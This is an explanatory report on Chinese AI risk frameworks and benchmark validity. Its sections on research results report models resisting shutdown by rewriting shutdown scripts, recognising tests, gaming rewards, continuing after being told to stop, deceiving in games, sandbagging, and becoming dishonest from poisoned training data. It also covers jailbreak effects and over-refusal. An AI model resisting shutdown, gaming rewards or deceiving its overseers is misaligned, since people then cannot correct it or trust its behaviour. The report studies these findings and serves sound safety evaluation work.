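| Agent that assesses patients and refuses or books appointments | Medical | Plans and acts alone | One clinic | Considerable |
| The same agent | Medical | Plans and acts alone | 5,000 clinics | Major |

The last step changes neither the model nor its benchmark scores. If the agent wrongly turns away one patient in 10,000, a clinic that sees 100 patients a day will have a case about every 100 days, and 5,000 such clinics will have about 50 a day. A software update that doubles the error rate would also reach every clinic at once.

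Grading is harder when the dimensions point in different directions. Imagine that a regulator scores each one from 1 to 5 and considers two systems:

| System | Setting | Intelligence | Scale | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that runs experiments in one virus laboratory | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 25 |
| Homework helper with 100 million users | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 45 |

Adding the scores gives a tie, while multiplying them makes the homework helper look much more dangerous. Many people would rank the laboratory as riskier, because a single failure there could be catastrophic. A grader who shares that view needs a rule that lets an extreme setting override a small scale.

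The three dimensions don't directly cover safeguards or propensity. Two equally capable agents in the same setting, with the same number of users, could get the same grade even if one regularly ignored instructions. TC260 introduces the dimensions as examples, not a complete list, so a grader may be able to take this into account. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a separate scheme with thresholds for particular dangerous abilities.

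TC260 wants the grade to determine the response. Wen similarly argues that companies should match their safety measures to the specific risks they find rather than look for one fixed balance between safety and innovation. Under such a system, the clinic could launch its first chatbot with few checks but would need far more before connecting the agent to 5,000 clinics.

### From a risk to its countermeasures

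Version 3.0 groups its technical countermeasures under the same three branches as its risks, so readers can find the remedies for each type of risk. Chapters on governance and safety guidelines follow. The governance chapter covers overall policy, regulators' skills, company management, international consensus and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision. The guidelines address four groups: model developers, those who build and deploy applications, those who run them and those who use them.

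TC260 has added a risk management framework for agents as an appendix. It takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text, three times as many as the grading principles. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes an earlier 90-page TC260 report that sorts agent risks by perception, planning, memory and action, and matches 11 threats with countermeasures. Planning, memory and tool use reappear among the agent risks in version 3.0, so the report may well have been a source.

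According to Concordia AI's newsletter, the 90-page report mainly covers near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread. But the report also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help against a more serious loss of control too.

The May 2026 guidelines from the CAC and other authorities give a practical example of a countermeasure. Developers must get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. If someone planted false bank details in the purchasing agent's memory, the system would ideally:

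1. notice that a familiar supplier has a new account number
2. hold the payment and ask an employee to confirm it
3. stop the agent from making similar payments
4. restore a clean copy of its memory

The employee in the second step is a safeguard only if the agent rarely requests approval. Someone who has to approve 300 payments a day will probably stop reading them.

Other remedies are much less substantial. In version 2.0, TC260 warned that open-source models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". It proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread from these models, a response the Carnegie Endowment calls unsatisfying. The criticism is fair, because even if an assessment shows that a model is unsafe, criminals can keep using the copies they have already downloaded. China Daily reports that version 3.0 also calls for stronger management of the open-source ecosystem.

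### What officials say about testing

Two officials explained the approach to testing in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, said tests should reflect real settings and change as the technology does, with regular assessments and emergency tests throughout a system's life. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks.

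This use of tests differs from CAISI's. Tests that keep changing are better at finding new faults but worse for measuring progress. A regulator checking whether one hospital's agent is safe will probably prefer changing tests.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, conceded that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors (hidden ways in) in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. His admission is credible because he works for one of the bodies that drafted the framework and had little reason to exaggerate the gaps. TC260 has therefore listed some inherent risks, including data poisoning, that China does not yet have a routine way to check for.

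Three layers of checking are much more effective if they fail independently. If each layer misses 20% of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, will get past all three. But if a model can recognise tests in general and behave well in all of them, the layers may miss the same models, and the share that gets through could stay close to 20%. TC260 accepts that deceptive behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluation. Such behaviour could also distort the grading, since a model that hides its abilities will seem less intelligent and may get too low a grade.

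Reuters notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic advocates. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments and envisage outside researchers testing open models. Because these assessments are optional, a company that expects a bad result may not commission one.

### Aims and outside readings

TC260 calls promoting AI innovation its first priority and preventing risk its starting point, and does not treat the two as conflicting. The committee also writes for an international audience, publishing the Chinese and English texts together. It wants countries to agree on a global governance framework, with a prominent role for the World AI Cooperation Organization. In Version 3.0, it commits to studying shared norms for catastrophic AI risks.

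Readers disagree about how much the attention to loss of control means. AI Safety in China noted version 1.0's "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". After version 2.0, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, calling the move from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in governance logic. A commentary on the regulator's own site was unlikely to be critical, but President Xi Jinping has since addressed the subject himself, saying in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

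Other evidence suggests less urgency. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control from artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low governance priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, the Chinese government had raised AI safety for discussion but had not decided its position. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

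These readings are compatible. Officials can include a danger because it would be terrible and still spend most of their time on more likely ones. "Loss of control" also covers a wide range. The "operational loss of control" in the May guidelines could mean an agent that deletes the wrong files, which is very different from the power-seeking AI in version 1.0. Counting every use of the phrase as concern about human extinction would overstate officials' concern, but version 3.0 does list risks to human survival among those that call for timely action.

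Beijing takes the risk seriously but is not willing to slow development on American terms. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing frontier AI development worldwide, which would need China's cooperation. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia as saying that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms. The article also says that Beijing released version 3.0 "quietly", which is hard to reconcile with an opening ceremony and interviews on state television.

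## Red lines, yellow lines and risk benchmarks from Chinese institutes

TC260 grades risks on three dimensions, none of which is a test score. Two Chinese research institutes have tried to connect a list of risks to measurements. Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, sets warning lines for each risk and judges each risk separately. Beijing-AISI tests models on 94 kinds of risk and ranks the models. The Shanghai method is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a good result on one risk can't cancel out a bad result on another.

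### How the Shanghai framework draws its lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. It covers risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance, according to AI45Lab's *Publications*, the project's own document list. In July 2025 the laboratory applied the framework to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

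The method starts by breaking each harm into three parts, which the laboratory calls E-T-C analysis. Suppose the harm is an attack on a city's water supply (the answers here are invented):

| Part of the analysis | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment (E) | Where does the model run, and what can it reach? | An agent with internet access and nobody checking its commands |
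| Threat source (T) | Who or what would cause the harm? | A criminal group with no expert hackers |
| Enabling capability (C) | What must the model be able to do? | Find several software flaws and use them in sequence |

The harm occurs only when the three combine in a particular way, so changing any one of them may prevent it. For instance, the company running the agent could cut off its internet access even if the developer could not make the model worse at hacking.

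The analysis produces two lines for each risk. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, such as the group shutting off the water. A yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to that outcome, such as the model breaking into a realistic company network without help. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning. The two lines create three zones:

| Zone | What it means | Required action |
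|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable risk | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | The model has crossed the early-warning line | Stronger countermeasures and controlled deployment |
| Red | The model has crossed the intolerable line | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

In practice, testers rely mostly on the yellow line, because they can build a simulated network and see whether a model gets through it, but they can't shut off a city's water to find out whether the model belongs in the red zone. Western AI companies' safety policies similarly attach actions to thresholds.

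The laboratory takes its guiding principle from the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should grow at the same pace, forming a 45-degree line when plotted against each other.

### The first verdicts

None of the 18 models crossed a red line in July 2025. The results for the seven risk areas were:

| Risk area | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model past the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model past the yellow line |
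| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

The laboratory tested collusion by having several agents commit fraud together. It did not assign collusion a risk zone, because the risk depends on more than a model's capability.

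The persuasion result shows a weakness in the zones. Most of the models were persuasive enough to fall in the yellow zone, which calls for controlled deployment, but 13 of the 18 were open models that anyone could already download. Deployment of an open model can only be controlled if someone tests the model before release.

The result for biology and chemistry is harder to act on. Shanghai AI Laboratory rated models green for finding errors in laboratory protocols, but yellow for knowledge and reasoning about hazardous biology and chemistry. It said it would need detailed threat modelling to reach a firmer conclusion. A developer with this result should probably still apply the yellow-zone measures, because treating uncertain results as green would let developers avoid stricter measures by running fewer tests.

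The hazardous-knowledge tests also recorded whether models refused to answer. Evaluators should keep the results for knowledge and refusal separate, because a model can look safe either because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to share it, and a jailbreak only overcomes refusal.

The label "uncontrolled AI research and development" is misleading because the test was for models that appear to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing a different one. A model that is very capable at AI research could therefore easily get a green result if it had no hidden aims.

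The overall verdicts on self-replication and on sandbagging, one of the deception tests, are yellow even though most models were green. The verdicts seem to reflect the riskiest models rather than the typical one, which is sensible in a warning system. But the finding that no red line was crossed applies only to the models the laboratory tested, which included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but not the larger Opus 4, released at the same time.

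A model's safety can also decline steadily within the green zone without triggering any action. Newer models had lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, a trend the laboratory noticed because it reported scores as well as zones. It also ran 12 general capability benchmarks, some of them with Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, to compare a model's risks with its overall ability.

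### Version 1.5

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, for version 1.5 of their technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. In February 2026 they updated five of the seven areas, but not biology or chemistry, where the first report had left the most doubt. The summary table also no longer gives a zone for each experiment, which makes it harder to see whether the newer models had crossed any lines.

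For hacking, Liu and colleagues distinguished the risk that a model might help a human attacker from the risk that it might carry out the whole attack itself. They tested the first with capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, one of the benchmarks CAISI had used. The models quickly solved easy and medium challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The models often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes.

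Liu and colleagues tested autonomous attacks with PACEbench, which Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed with two other Chinese institutions. According to AI Safety in China, a model in the original version may have to work out which of several machines is vulnerable, use several weaknesses in sequence and get past real defences. Seven models succeeded at some tasks with a single weakness but did much worse on networks of several machines. None got past a web application firewall, which filters malicious requests to a website. Liu and colleagues added 17 complex scenarios, for a total of 32 test environments.

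PACEbench includes defences, so it is more realistic in that respect than UK AISI's early ranges, which had none. PACEbench concluded that the models of the time did not pose a significant threat in real attacks. That was reasonable given the results, but it is out of date because GPT-6 Astra has since solved Zero Energy, the UK range with stronger security controls. A model with that ability would presumably be past a yellow line for hacking, so the July 2025 verdict should not reassure anyone about current models.

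Liu and colleagues also tested a defence in which one AI attacks a system and another repairs it over repeated rounds. This improved the rate at which the defending AI fixed vulnerabilities. Work of this kind could better protect the systems a model might attack, whereas a red-zone verdict can only stop the model.

In the persuasion tests, one model tried to change another's opinion, and the testers measured how far that opinion shifted. Reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations. A new training method reduced these shifts by up to 62.36% without harming general ability.

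One model persuading another is a different problem from a chatbot manipulating people. The training appears to make models harder to persuade, which could stop a supplier's AI sales agent from talking a company's AI purchasing agent into a bad deal. It would not make a human customer harder to persuade. Tests between models are cheap and easy to repeat, but they are weak evidence about people unless someone checks that the same arguments work on both.

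On deception, Liu and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of bad training data makes a model dishonest well beyond the subject of that data. They found that contaminating 1–5% of the training examples was enough. A company fine-tuning a model on 10,000 customer conversations could cause the problem with as few as 100 bad ones. Reducing the share of bad examples improved honesty only slightly, so removing most of them may not fix most of the dishonesty. The result also gives some experimental support for the data risks on TC260's list.

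Agents can also learn unsafe behavior after training. Liu and colleagues found that some agents learned to game their reward or reused unsafe tools as they added to their memories and built their own tools. Reminding them about safety gave only superficial protection. The testers also monitored an AI agent called OpenClaw on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Contact with other agents there, however, did not seem to make OpenClaw less safe.

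### From seven areas to five

Concordia AI and its partners had regrouped the risks by the summer of 2026. Yicai's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) reports that a forum in Shanghai released five results on 19 July, including an emergency plan and rules for grading risks. The forum's releases included version 2.0 of Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Xinhua's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026) reports that the platform tracks over 80 models from 16 companies and that a related database lists more than 200 risk benchmarks.

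The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Biology and chemistry now have separate headings, which should make it harder for testers to neglect chemistry. Loss of control includes self-replication, self-improvement and covert action, which the 2025 study split across three areas. Collusion no longer has its own heading, which is surprising now that companies are connecting their agents to one another.

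Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) uses the same five areas. The model is a later version of the DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI tested in the spring, and "systemic risk" here means serious harm from advanced AI, which is closer to the EU's usage than to the *International AI Safety Report*'s. Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol:

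| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but can't complete an attack on a live target alone |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on selected benchmarks and may help with laboratory troubleshooting |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but other models did better on advanced reasoning and hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Makes attempts that are easier to spot than its predecessor's, but avoids harmful persuasion less than other models |
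| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy or improve itself, but sometimes resists being shut down |

The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. But its behaviour depended heavily on the deployment environment, the first part of E-T-C analysis. In 40% of relevant tests without external guardrails, it rewrote the script that would have shut it down. With guardrails, the rate was 12%.

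Deliberate attacks had a larger effect. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The results with guardrails apply to customers of a protected service, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them, so the results without guardrails apply to a determined attacker.

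Concordia AI found that the model often recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test, so the figures need some caution. Recognising the test may have made the model behave better, because testers were watching, or worse, because nothing real was at stake. Concordia AI's summary also does not assign the model to a zone. Without a line set in advance, two regulators could reach opposite decisions even about a 40% rate of resisting shutdown, which sounds serious.

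DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, which is an obvious reason for suspicion. Concordia AI says it agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the outcome, designed and ran the tests itself, and did not let DeepSeek review or veto the findings. The unflattering shutdown and jailbreak results also make the assessment more credible, although DeepSeek could have chosen not to commission it.

### How ForesightSafety Bench scores models

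Beijing-AISI and its academic partners started from a much longer list. They argue that existing evaluations, including the July 2025 Shanghai study, concentrate on known hazards and reuse too much old test material. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, divide AI safety into 20 areas, which they call pillars, and 94 narrower dimensions:

| Tier | Pillars | What it covers |
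|---|---|---|
| Fundamental safety | 7 | Harmful content, such as hate speech and help with crime; privacy; risky behaviour by agents |
| Extended safety | 5 | Robots; scientific research; social manipulation; the environment; catastrophic and existential risks |
| Industrial safety | 8 | Use in particular fields, such as healthcare, finance, education and employment |

This is primarily a taxonomy, though it also serves as a benchmark. The six pillars on content and privacy have five dimensions each, so they account for 30 of the 94 dimensions. Help with crime, for example, includes financial crime, hacking and weapons.

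The main measure for harmful content is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = unsafe responses / attempts to obtain one

A model that gives 80 unsafe responses to 1,000 harmful requests has a rate of 8%, and a lower rate means a safer model. Tong and colleagues combined results from all three tiers to rank 18 models by safety. They also tested the defences of 22 models with and without five jailbreak methods.

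Anthropic's Claude models did best, and the DeepSeek and GPT models matched them or came close. Nearly all the models did well on fundamental and industrial safety, except on risky behaviour by agents. They did much worse on robots, scientific research, social manipulation and existential risks. Some agents continued a task after a person told them to stop, and some models deceived opponents in strategic games without being prompted to.

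Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had longer to train models against familiar harms such as hate speech. They also think that models have learned to avoid forbidden words without understanding the intention behind a request. Both explanations are plausible and would account for the models' unusual weakness in science, where a dangerous question can look like an ordinary research question.

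In the study, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning, was less safe on several measures than the standard DeepSeek-V3.2. Tong and colleagues treat this as evidence that better reasoning tends to erode safety. But two versions of one model can't establish a general rule, and DeepSeek may have put less safety training into Speciale. The results also include a counterexample, since Gemini 3 Flash Preview was much safer on fundamental measures than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

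### How the rankings moved under attack

Jailbreaks changed how the models ranked. Meta's Llama models looked robust when testers made harmful requests directly, but jailbreaks raised the success rates of those requests several-fold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude. The Claude models held up much better, and some of their rates even fell, perhaps because a jailbreak's wording can make a request look suspicious.

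Tong and colleagues attribute the difference to two kinds of defence. "Soft" defences mainly block suspicious input, so attackers can get past them by disguising the request, while "hard" defences keep working as the model writes its response. Attacks were particularly effective in science ethics and environmental safety, where testers could present harmful requests as academic enquiry or as ways to improve an industrial process.

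A model therefore has at least two safety ranks, one with attacks and one without, and the right one depends on the user. The results without attacks matter most for a school whose pupils sometimes ask foolish questions, while a government worried about terrorists needs the results with attacks.

### What one rank across 94 dimensions can mean

A single ranking needs some rule for how much each risk counts, and even treating everything equally does not settle it. Consider two invented models, with a failure rate for each tier of ForesightSafety Bench:

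| Tier | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental safety | 2% | 8% |
| Extended safety | 40% | 28% |
| Industrial safety | 4% | 8% |

An evaluator could give every pillar the same weight, which gives extended safety 5/20, or 25%, of the total. Another could give every tier the same weight, which raises its share to a third. A third evaluator might consider the extended risks more severe and give them half. The combined failure rates would then be:

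| Weighting | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each pillar | 12.3% | 13.0% | A |
| Equal weight for each tier | 15.3% | 14.7% | B |
| Half the weight on extended safety | 21.5% | 18.0% | B |

The models' behaviour is identical in all three rows. Model A ranks higher when extended safety has less than about 29% of the weight, and Model B ranks higher above that. The test results can't show whether the weight should be above or below 29%.

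Evaluators could weight each risk by how much harm a failure would do and how often people would encounter the situation, which would make the score something like an expected loss. But most of these numbers are missing, especially for the rarest and most severe risks. Any weights would therefore mostly reflect the evaluator's priorities, which is acceptable if the evaluator publishes the weights and shows how the ranking changes under different ones.

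Averaging also gives any single danger little weight in the overall score. If all 94 dimensions counted equally, a model that went from never failing the self-replication tests to always failing them would see its overall failure rate rise by only 1.1 percentage points, and a slight improvement in politeness could offset that rise. Ranking the models discards even more information, because two neighbouring models might differ by a fraction of a point or by 20 points.

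A rank is more trustworthy when one model beats another on nearly every measure, because the weights then hardly matter. This is probably true of the Claude models' top rank, since they did well in all three tiers and under attack. Ranks in the middle of the table deserve much less trust. For most users, ForesightSafety Bench's 20 pillar scores are more useful than its overall rank. A hospital or a robot maker, for example, would learn more from the few pillars that concern it.

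The Shanghai zones avoid the weighting problem because each risk is rated separately. A red result for self-replication would stop a release however well the model did on everything else. However, somebody has to decide where each line goes, which also involves judging severity, and a model just below a line gets the same treatment as one far below it.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, combines test results into risk levels. In November 2025 it published safety tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, and put coding models as a group at medium risk.

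The tests covered three kinds of task, and the risks differed considerably between them:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Turning text into code | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts |
| Rewriting code | Models resisted malicious requests 53.7% of the time |
| Explaining code in words | Models made errors, but CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower |

CAICT rated the risk from turning text into code as high. In that test, 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes, and models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attack prompts. Readers who see only the medium rating for the whole group will miss this. A company that wants help understanding old software can reasonably rely on the lower-risk result for explaining code. But a criminal will choose the task the models help him with most, so a regulator worried about malware should give that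 task most of the weight.

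## Whether benchmark scores measure danger

CAICT's risk levels, like CAISI's capability scores and the Shanghai zones, depend on tests measuring what their users think they measure. But leaked questions can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and small computing budgets can make it look safer. A high score on a realistic task is still good evidence that a model has the skill, but a low score, or good behaviour in a safety test, is much weaker evidence that the model is harmless.

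### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Nobody can directly observe an AI model's hacking ability or harmlessness either, so evaluators can only choose tasks that seem to call for the trait, score the model on them, and argue that the score reflects the trait.

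Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well researchers make that argument. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A team of 29 experts then read the 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed an existing one. Almost all of them had a weakness in at least one area:

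| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses a contested definition (among those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Contested definitions are a particular problem for safety, because people can easily agree on whether a program runs but may not agree on whether an answer is harmless.

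Even a clear definition doesn't help if the questions are unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

When two of the review's experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers academic papers published up to 2024, not the private tasks and simulated networks that UK AISI uses. It gives good reason to ask UK AISI for evidence that its tests are valid, but it doesn't show that the institute has none.

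### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Some safety benchmarks turn out to measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this across dozens of models:

1. They collected the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of general capability, such as mathematics and common sense.
2. They calculated the single weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most, and used it as a capability score.
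3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark.
4. They measured how closely the two rankings matched, from 100% (the same order) through 0% (no relation) to −100% (the reverse order).

For chat models, the results included these, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Match with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
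| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GCG | Resists automated jailbreaks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with model capability. A developer could raise its score on one of these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this practice safetywashing.

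The last row of the table has a different meaning, since more capable models did worse on WMDP by knowing more about hazardous biology. General ability is a poor measure of safety, but it is a fairly good warning that a model may have dangerous knowledge, which is one ingredient of misuse.

Two years later, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check on 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded. They compared the benchmarks with one another as well as with capability. Two tests that both measure bias should rank models in a similar order, but tests of the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often did not.

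BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

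The format of a test also affected the rankings. Benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI judge, tended to agree more than benchmarks that shared a subject.

Tests of refusal did better in that those using harmful requests and those using harmless ones clearly measured different things. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A refusal score therefore needs an over-refusal score beside it, because a model that refused everything would get full marks for refusing harmful requests.

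Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between bias tests doesn't prove that the tests are bad. "Bias" may be several things that aren't closely correlated. Either way, a good score on one bias test gives an official little evidence about how a model would do on another.

### What a full score hides

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. This can happen quickly. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

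The last score is for a revised version of the test. Vellum, a software company that reproduces OpenAI's figures, gives 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. These percentages fit a set of 41 problems, of which the three models would have solved 40, 36 and 30. The original set had 48 problems, so scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable, but a difference of seven problems could not explain most of the rise.

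Tests of dangerous skills are saturating, as are tests of skills that are not dangerous in themselves, such as research mathematics. In July 2026, the most cyber-capable American models fully exploited only about half of the vulnerabilities in ExploitBench. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 100% on ExploitBench.

The IRT calculation that CAISI uses also can't estimate the ability of a model that solves every task, unless the evaluator adds an assumption about how able models can be. In the formula, the chance of success always rises with ability, so a higher ability always fits a perfect record better than a lower one. Nor can the benchmark measure further improvement, since the next model could be twice as good at hacking and get the same 100%.

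A perfect benchmark score can overstate what a model can do. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on an exploit benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have learned about the older flaws from its training data, or the new tasks may be harder. Either way, the original score did not show that it could exploit nearly any flaw. Still, a model that exploits 39% of unfamiliar flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

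### One right answer and sixteen in a row

A model that scores 97% on a benchmark may not get the same question right next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. They put each question to 18 models six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model is right on a single try and how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four variants four times.

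| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. If errors fell at random, the drop would be much larger. GPT-6.2 Astra's score would fall from 97.8% to about 70% (0.978¹⁶), but it fell only to 92.4% because errors cluster on the same questions. A model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, so asking again is a poor safeguard against this kind of mistake.

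Unreliability can make a model more or less dangerous, depending on the harm. It makes accidents more likely, so the single-try score understates the risk to a hospital. But it can also hinder an attacker. If an attack has 32 steps, as in UK AISI's range The Last Ones, and the model can't correct a mistake, 99% reliability at each step gives a 72% chance of finishing, while 97% gives only 38%. Unreliability hinders an attacker much less if they can repeat a failed step.

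Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had got wrong, so the 86% is not an error rate for everyday questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers also counted refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions 1.6% of the time, which lowered its consistency score by 4.4 percentage points.

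### What novices did in a laboratory

High scores on biology questions raise the worry that a model could help an untrained person make a virus. Uplift studies that use written tasks, such as UK AISI's protocol-writing experiment, support that worry. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in the laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public trial of its kind.

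The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five harmless tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

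| Measure | With AI | Internet alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimated success on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The trial found no statistically significant difference on the main measure or on any single task, but its results are compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or more than doubling success. The internet group had a 6.6% success rate, and applying the main measure's interval to that rate gives a range of 1.6% to 17% with AI.

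The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results favoured AI. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled estimate of 1.42 after seeing that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than a planned result. Even so, it seems more likely that AI helped modestly than that it didn't help at all.

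The same models did very well on biology benchmarks, so the trial suggests that those benchmarks overstated what a novice could do with the models. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise wrong advice, though the trial did not test this. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In UK AISI's studies, by contrast, heavier use was associated with greater success.

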